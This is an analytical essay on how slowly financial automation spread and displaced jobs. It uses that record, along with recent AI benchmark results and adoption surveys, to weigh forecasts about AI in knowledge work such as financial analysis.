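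A technology can also arrive well before it is widely used. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that the gap between rich and poor countries in how soon a technology arrives has narrowed, while the gap in how intensively they use it has grown. In finance, most big brokers offered robo-advice within a few years of the start-ups doing so, yet it covered about 2% of American retail assets in 2024.

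Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of a technology no longer follows a logistic S-curve once the data measure how much people use it as well as how many have it. A likely reason is that the share of people who own something can't exceed 100%, while the amount each of them uses it can keep rising.

The finance cases show no clear shortening of the delay. An electronic broker took about eight years, from 1993 to 2001, to claim 60% of brokered spot currency trading between banks. Electronic trading took about 25 years from the first wave of platforms to reach half of the corporate bond market. Robo-advice is the newest of the three and has spread least. These cases come from rich countries and cover only a few decades, so they can't overturn the international result, but they suggest that the delay depends more on the kind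 of market than on the decade.

### What Congress heard about offices in 1985

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (December 1985) gave Congress a forecast for all American office work, which employed about 45 million people. It predicted that offices would automate faster and more thoroughly than farms or factories had, because they could buy equipment a little at a time and most did similar work. It expected nearly every office to have a computer by the mid-1990s. Job growth would most likely slow and employment would eventually fall, with clerks hit hardest. The report compared the labour savings to water building up behind a dam of institutional inertia.

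The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that managerial, professional, technical and clerical jobs would grow by about 28% between 1982 and 1995. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this projection gave too little weight to technology. BLS tied each occupation to the growth of the industries that employed it, and its analysts used their judgement to adjust for new machines. It projected that some occupations that had shrunk between 1979 and 1982 would grow again because it blamed the recession for their decline.

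Computers did reach nearly every office, but office employment kept growing to 2000, fastest among managers and professionals and slowly among clerks. The assessment was therefore right about adoption and about which workers were most exposed. It was wrong to expect total office employment to fall, though it had called the fall "by no means certain".

Its framework explains why job forecasts are so much harder than adoption forecasts. The number of workers is the volume of work divided by the work each person gets through, so approximately

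growth in jobs = growth in volume − growth in output per worker

A rise of 28% over 13 years is 1.9% a year. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how much information offices would handle, differ by two percentage points a year on growth in output per worker, and disagree about whether the country would gain 28% more office jobs or none. Unlike an adoption forecast, a displacement forecast depends on the small difference between two large and uncertain numbers, the growth in work and the growth in output per worker, so a modest error in either can reverse its sign.

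The same calculation applies to Citi's forecast for American banks. Flat bank employment might mean that software saved little labour, or that it saved as much as Citi expected but the banks needed that labour for more loans, payments and compliance work. The staff totals are consistent with both explanations.

### Weighing the explanations

Rising volume is the best explanation for why the predicted job losses didn't happen. It softened the effect of cash machines on tellers, and corporate bond desks are still adding a few people. But higher volume doesn't always protect jobs. Bank share desks cut staff while their revenue rose, and teller jobs fell steeply once customers had mobile banking. Cheaper service creates more work only while customers still want what the worker does. Rising volume also doesn't explain why adoption was late.

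People usually blame incumbents when automation spreads more slowly than predicted. The best evidence is Globex, because the rule on its trading hours changed while the exchange stayed the same. Globex struggled while the exchange's members kept it closed during the pits' trading hours, and the E-Mini succeeded on it once a contract could trade by day. But newcomers that faced no such veto often struggled too, including INTEX, most of the exchange-like bond platforms and, for years, the Frankfurt exchange. They struggled mainly because their users had too few other traders to deal with. Robo-advice is stronger evidence against blaming incumbents, because established firms did more than the start-ups to spread it.

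Standardisation is a better guide to how far automation goes than to when it starts. Spot currency trading is much more electronic than trading in currency options, and shares moved to screens long before most corporate bonds did. But a Chicago interest-rate future was as standardised in 1985 as it was in 2004, when its trading pit emptied, so standardisation can't explain why the pit lasted those 19 years. Robo-advisors' portfolios are about as standardised as financial products can be, and most savers still don't use them. The explanation is useful in practice because forecasters can check how standardised a product is before they make a prediction.

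Regulation has sometimes sped up automation. Regulation NMS helped to end the New York Stock Exchange's dominance in trading its own listed stocks within about four years, but it came three decades after Congress had told the SEC to promote a market linked by computers. A.T. Kearney counted on a retirement-advice rule that a court later struck down. In 1996, regulators let firms trade on Frankfurt's screens from London and Chicago, which made it possible for traders to leave the Bund pit, though no regulator ordered them to.

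The remaining explanation, and the obvious one for the missed predictions about online broking, currency trading and robo-advisors, is that customers don't switch. Greenwich's finding from around 2005 that many institutions did not want to trade currencies electronically has held up well. But saying that customers don't switch comes close to restating the result, and it doesn't explain why savers who ignored robo-advisors moved trillions of dollars into index funds. The difference is probably that an adviser can buy an index fund for a client, who then pays less for the fund and keeps the adviser, while a robo-advisor, as A.T. Kearney described it to consumers, meant giving up the human adviser.

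None of the five explanations covers every case, and they apply at different stages. Standardisation limits how much trading can move to electronic systems. Incumbents and the tendency of trading to stay where it already takes place delay the move, and rules can end the delay. Customers decide whether a service aimed at individuals grows, and volume then determines what happens to the staff. The forecasts that failed worst usually assumed that one of these factors would not matter.

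Some of the error had other causes. A.T. Kearney's robo-advisor forecast, for instance, started from a figure that was far too high.

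## How far does the finance record carry over to AI in knowledge work?

In most of the finance cases, the technology worked long before most people used it. Researchers at Berkeley had a prototype electronic stock exchange in 1975, and Frankfurt's electronic exchange operated for more than eight years before it took trading in the Bund contract from London. If AI in offices follows the same path, its abilities will develop well before they are widely used, and job losses will come later and be smaller than forecast. Whether it follows that path depends on what held the earlier systems back and whether AI faces the same obstacles.

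### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that it does is the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published in April 2025. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant. The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes their claim as placing AI in the line of electricity, the car and the internet. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, splits the process into four stages:

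1. Researchers improve the models.
2. Companies build products on them, such as a code editor.
3. Some people adopt the products and learn what they are good for.
4. Organisations, jobs and laws change to make full use of them.

A different obstacle slows each stage. A model can pass the bar exam and still be of little help to lawyers, because their daily work isn't answering exam questions. People take time to learn a tool, and firms wait for evidence that it is safe. The last stage is the slowest because many people have to change at once. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says this stage takes decades and has hardly begun even in software engineering.

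His main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric generators. The gains came when they rebuilt factories around the assembly line, which took 40 years. The New York Stock Exchange's SuperDOT was similar to replacing the engines, since it sent orders electronically to the same specialists who had always filled them.

Narayanan also distinguishes having a tool from using it a lot. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

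In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had been wrong to dismiss the sense that AI is moving unusually fast as a cognitive bias. A new ability now reaches hundreds of millions of people as soon as a company releases it, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor still deny that use is growing at record speed. Almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

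The forecast that AI adoption will happen "over decades" gives no level of adoption or date, so nobody can test it as they could the Citi and A.T. Kearney forecasts, which turned out wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably decline to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think people's choices could lead to very different futures.

The most useful addition since 2025 is a proposal to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It comes from a paper whose coauthors include Kapoor and Narayanan, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, gets 70% of tasks right. It may succeed on the same 70% every time, or it may fail on any task three times in ten. In the first case, a bank could hand over the tasks the agent always gets right, but in the second it would have to check all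 of the agent's work. In the talk, Narayanan also counts whether an agent copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell when it has failed, and makes only recoverable mistakes. Across about two years of models from three companies, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Narayanan's evidence on jobs is weaker. He cites cash machines as a case where automation led to more bank branches and more tellers, but leaves out the fall of about 43% in teller numbers since 2010. His other examples, software engineers, radiologists and translators, have kept their jobs so far, but so did tellers for 30 years after the first big push to install the machines.

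Even some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor accept their view that AI will affect the labour market slowly. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor report that Thompson agrees with them on this but disagrees about the risks. *AI is not normal technology* says the two are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

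### What general models change

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the slow precedents are the wrong comparison for AI. Its example is a hospital that buys a program to predict sepsis and has to hold meetings, pay millions, connect the program to its systems and train its doctors. Finance automation was like this too. Globex, for example, cost Reuters about $100 million. A general model is different because one person can start using it for a new task by describing the task, without waiting for their employer and sometimes against its rules.

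The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The two figures come from different questions and probably from different groups of doctors. The same problem produced three different figures for AI use in British finance.

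Cheaper, quicker development would have removed only a small part of the delays at Globex and in Frankfurt. Building Globex took nearly five of the roughly 17 years between the members' vote and the emptying of the Eurodollar pit. Frankfurt already had its screens when it listed the Bund contract, so building them explains none of its delay.

General models also avoid a second obstacle, the need for many users to switch together, which the finance record suggests matters more than the first. A trader gains nothing by moving to a screen where nobody else trades, but an analyst who drafts a report with AI saves time whether or not other analysts do. Index funds are therefore a better guide than Chicago's trading pits. Their share grew steadily because each saver could switch alone.

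Liability remains, and a simple calculation shows why it matters. Let c be the cost of having a person check one piece of work, e the share of pieces with a serious mistake, and L the cost of a mistake that nobody catches. If checking catches every mistake, a firm saves money by skipping it only when

e × L < c

Suppose checking a document costs $20 and a missed mistake costs $5,000. Skipping the check saves money only if the model makes mistakes in fewer than 0.4% of documents, or one in 250. A model that is right 95% of the time can do the drafting, but people still have to check its work, because skipping the check would cost $250 a document on average. If a mistake costs only $200, the same model can work unchecked. If a model can identify its doubtful answers, people have to check only those.

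Regulators, customers and internal risk rules affect both L and the amount of checking a firm must do regardless of cost. A more capable model helps by lowering e, but some obstacles lie outside the model. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the argument that agents have to fail in real conditions to learn, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so slow learning only shows that a program learns inefficiently, and future programs may learn more efficiently.

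Its biggest disagreement is about AI that does AI research, which it expects to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, after which present limits would stop mattering. The finance record has no comparable case. The closest is the British government's 2011 review, which expected programs to design trading algorithms, but even there people chose the goals and built the design programs. Narayanan answers that such a loop could improve models without removing the delays outside the laboratory. The finance record partly supports him, because many of its delays were of that kind, but it contains no example of a machine that got better at everything at once.

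### How fast the models have improved

The best evidence on that point is the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which tests AI agents on 240 projects of the kind freelancers are paid to do, across 23 areas of digital work. The score is the share of projects on which reviewers judge the agent's work at least as good as a professional's.

| Date | Agent | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent | 2.5% |
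| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The 2026 figures come from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Nothing in the finance record changed this fast across so many kinds of work. Frankfurt's share of Bund trading rose faster at its peak, but that was one contract on one exchange.

The score's future path is harder to predict. An S-curve that passes exactly through 2.5% and 41.3% would reach about 95% after another 13 months if its ceiling is 100%, but just under 60% if its ceiling is 60%. The later steps of some projects may also be harder than the earlier ones, which would bend the curve in a way that no simple formula captures.

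The score measures capability on freelance projects, which usually start with a written brief. Someone has already decided what needs doing, and in many office jobs making that decision is a large part of the work. Forty-one percent is also an average, so a client can't use it to predict which projects will come out well. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* reports that a general assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change Narayanan's mind. An agent that matches a professional on two projects in five is a long way towards that, but a client could not yet leave it to work unsupervised.

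Software shows what happens when people adopt such tools fully. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's report on a securities filing (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Satya Nadella had earlier put AI's share of Microsoft's code at 30%.

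Narayanan thinks that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, with the rest spent deciding what to build and making sure that it works for customers. If AI did the coding third instantly and changed nothing else, an engineer would get through

1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

times as much work. A 45-fold rise doesn't fit that. If the original split was right, engineers now spend at most 1/45 of the old total time on each line, where deciding and checking alone used to take two-thirds. That is a cut of at least 30 times. Either AI has taken over much of the deciding and checking as well, or a line of code now represents far less work than it did in 2024. Probably both are true, since Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing.

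AI companies are the easiest place for AI to transform knowledge work. As the AI Futures Project points out, they face little regulation and are unusually good at using AI. They can also often test whether code works before anyone relies on it, whereas a bank may not learn for years whether it was right to make a loan.

### How finance firms use AI now

Three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI in 2024, and another 10% planned to within three years, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). But only 17% of the uses they reported involved foundation models, the large general models behind systems like ChatGPT. The rest relied on older kinds of AI, such as programs trained only to spot fraud. So the adoption figure mostly describes technology that the finance record already covers, and we can't tell from it whether general models spread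 differently.

It is also a poor measure of how much firms trust the systems. In the survey of 118 firms, nearly half of those using AI said they only partly understood it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The share of uses that made fully autonomous decisions, 2%, is a better measure of trust.

Swiss figures separate trials from real use more directly. The regulator FINMA surveyed about 400 financial institutions between November 2024 and January 2025. Around half used AI or were developing their first applications, and another quarter planned to do so within three years. Those with AI had an average of about five applications in operation and nine in development, so nearly two-thirds of these applications were not yet in use. Among the institutions using AI, 91% also used generative AI, which suggests that general models spread quickly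 once a firm allows them. FINMA did not measure how much work the AI did.

More recent statements are bolder. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed firms and financial authorities for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which describes AI as no longer "a peripheral experiment" in the industry. The chief executive of Finastra, whose survey found almost every British financial firm using AI, told Computer Weekly that firms had stopped debating whether to adopt it. Neither statement is about how much work AI does without review.

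Firms don't seem to think a lack of AI-specific rules is holding back adoption. Late in 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, asked large banks, newer banks and insurers about barriers to adoption. They broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Firms may have been polite to their supervisor, and they may also not want more rules. In separate sessions, chief risk officers discussed how to apply existing rules to explaining a model's output, the quality of its data and monitoring it in use. All three affect how much checking a firm has to do.

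The British survey is two years old, and models have changed a great deal since. The regulators opened a new one in July 2026 and gave firms until the end of the month to reply (Berchem 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). The share of AI uses without human review will be more informative than the share of firms using AI, which has little room left to rise.

### Tests on analysts' work

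A financial analyst reads company accounts, adjusts the figures to make companies comparable, and builds models to value them. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests AI agents on 927 questions that involve this work, at roughly the level of an investment banker two or three years into the job. The agents can search company filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator, with two hours for each question.

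Experts break each answer into a list of checks. Some are "dealbreakers", and an agent that misses one scores zero on the question. Otherwise the agent gets partial credit for the checks it passes. A stricter score counts only answers that pass every check. In June 2026 Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.86% on partial credit, and every model got fewer than 46% of the questions entirely right.

| Kind of question | Best scores, June 2026 |
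|---|---|
| Summaries, simple calculations, company earnings | Above 70% |
| Changes in disclosure, share-price reactions | Mid-60s |
| Adjusting accounts, comparing similar companies | 45–50% |
| Valuation models, prices paid in past takeovers | 23% or less |

Much as in the rest of the record, the standard tasks come first, and the work that needs judgement about what to include comes last. But one general model attempts all of them, whereas earlier systems did one each.

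AI scores on finance tests are rising, though a switch to a harder test hides some of the gain. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 led with 64.37% in May, after large gains in six months. Vals AI then replaced that version with one that has harder questions and stricter limits on rounding. Its notes on the change list a best score of 52%, probably from launch. By the end of August the best score was 60.60%, according to *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* (2026), a guide by AllMind, which sells research software. On Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026), which tests models on long credit agreements, the best score was 73.19% in August, and Vals AI stopped running the test because scores had levelled off. All these results are older than Claude Fable 5.2, so they understate what the best agents can do now.

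The scores also depend on which answers the examiners expected. One question was whether the health insurer Centene owed its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. The agent answered that some of Centene's state plans had paid rebates but that the company as a whole owed none. The examiners wanted a plain no for both years and took marks off. The test is fair in the sense that an analyst who knew the convention would have given the expected answer, but a client might have found the agent's answer more informative.

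People still do better than AI on complete reports. AllMind cites Deep FinResearch Bench, a test in which professional analysts' research reports scored 2.84 for quality on a four-point scale and AI reports scored 2.31.

An agent that gets fewer than half of its answers entirely right has an error rate far above the 0.4% in the invented example, so a person has to check everything that matters. Checking a summary is quick, but finding a mistake in a valuation model built from a long chain of calculations may take as long as building the model. AI is therefore most useful at present for the tasks where it is most accurate, which may explain why firms use it widely but rarely let it make decisions.

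### What AI researchers expected

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2016 when machines would be able to do various tasks. One task was to provide telephone banking as well as human operators without annoying customers more. This included one-off requests such as ordering a replacement card or explaining part of the bank's website. The median estimate was 8.2 years, or some time in 2024.

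That looks about right for the technical part, because language models could talk a customer through a website by then. The condition about annoying customers is harder to judge, and the best-known trial went badly. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice system, then reversed the decision within weeks. The staff union said calls had been increasing. One bank's mistake isn't enough to tell whether the task is possible, and a 2026 system would probably do better. But banks had not handed their telephone lines over to AI in 2024, so the researchers' answer was too early if read as a forecast of adoption.

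A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and colleagues, reported a forecast of at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. AI can probably do this already. Narayanan's team has had agents build an app and upload it to Apple's App Store. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system, a much harder job, for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected in their newsletter that Google had not released the code or checked whether the agents had copied it. They still thought the project added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help. But building a payments site is easier than getting a bank to use it for its payments.

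Outside finance, too, predictions about what machines can do have been a poor guide to what happens to people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists has grown since. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a description of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but its predictions about the effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo later agreed.

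### Combining the record with the evidence

Suppose someone forecasts that banks will employ 30% fewer financial analysts in ten years because of AI. The starting point is the base rate, or how often forecasts of this kind have come true in finance. Evidence that AI is different then moves the estimate. The calculation below illustrates the method, and most of its numbers are invented.

None of the five forecasts of job losses in the record came true, but five is too few to conclude that such forecasts have no chance of coming true. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a chance of 1 in 7, or 14%. But four of the forecasts were closely related, so the five may count as only two separate forecasts, which would give 1 in 4. A starting figure of 20% lies between the two.

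Let d be the chance that AI really is different, meaning that most of the old delays no longer apply. If it is different, suppose that the forecast has a 60% chance. If it isn't, the chance stays at 20%. Then

chance the forecast comes true = d × 60% + (1 − d) × 20%

Suppose that d, the probability that AI is different, is 25% before considering any evidence, which gives the forecast a 30% chance. The jump in the Remote Labor Index is not much more likely if the old delays have gone than if they remain, because capability also advanced faster than adoption in the old cases, when the delays were in full force. If the jump is twice as likely, the odds that AI is different double from 1:3 to 2:3, and d rises to 40%. Suppose also that the small share of AI uses in finance that go without review is half as likely if AI is different as it is otherwise. The odds then return to 1:3.

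| Evidence | d | Chance the forecast comes true |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 25% | 30% |
| Jump in capability | 40% | 36% |
| Jump in capability, and little use without review | 25% | 30% |
| Jump in capability, counted three times by mistake | 73% | 49% |
| Jump in capability, and a large rise in use without review | 77% | 51% |

The fourth row shows how easy it is to count overlapping evidence as independent. Scores on freelance projects, scores on analysts' questions and the share of code that AI writes all rose largely because the models got better. Someone who treats them as three independent pieces of evidence, each doubling the odds, multiplies the odds by eight. Counting Citi, Jenkins and Pandit as three independent forecasters in 2017 is the same mistake.

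In the last row, a hypothetical new survey finds far more decisions made without human review, a result assumed to be five times as likely if AI differs from the earlier cases. This result would move the estimate much more than another jump in test scores would, because in the earlier cases the technology was often capable early, but firms rarely handed over decisions quickly.

People who disagree about AI will mostly disagree about two of the invented numbers, the 60% and d. Someone at the AI Futures Project would probably raise the 60% to nearer 90%, since a system that improves itself could do the whole job, and would start with a much higher d. With 90% and a d of 80%, the chance is 76%. Narayanan would probably leave d near zero for the next decade, which gives a chance of about 20%.

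For a forecast that AI will draft half of all analysts' reports, the right comparison is the adoption forecasts, about half of which were met, nearly met or passed. Starting from a base rate of 50% instead of 20% changes the estimate more than the jump in the Remote Labor Index did.
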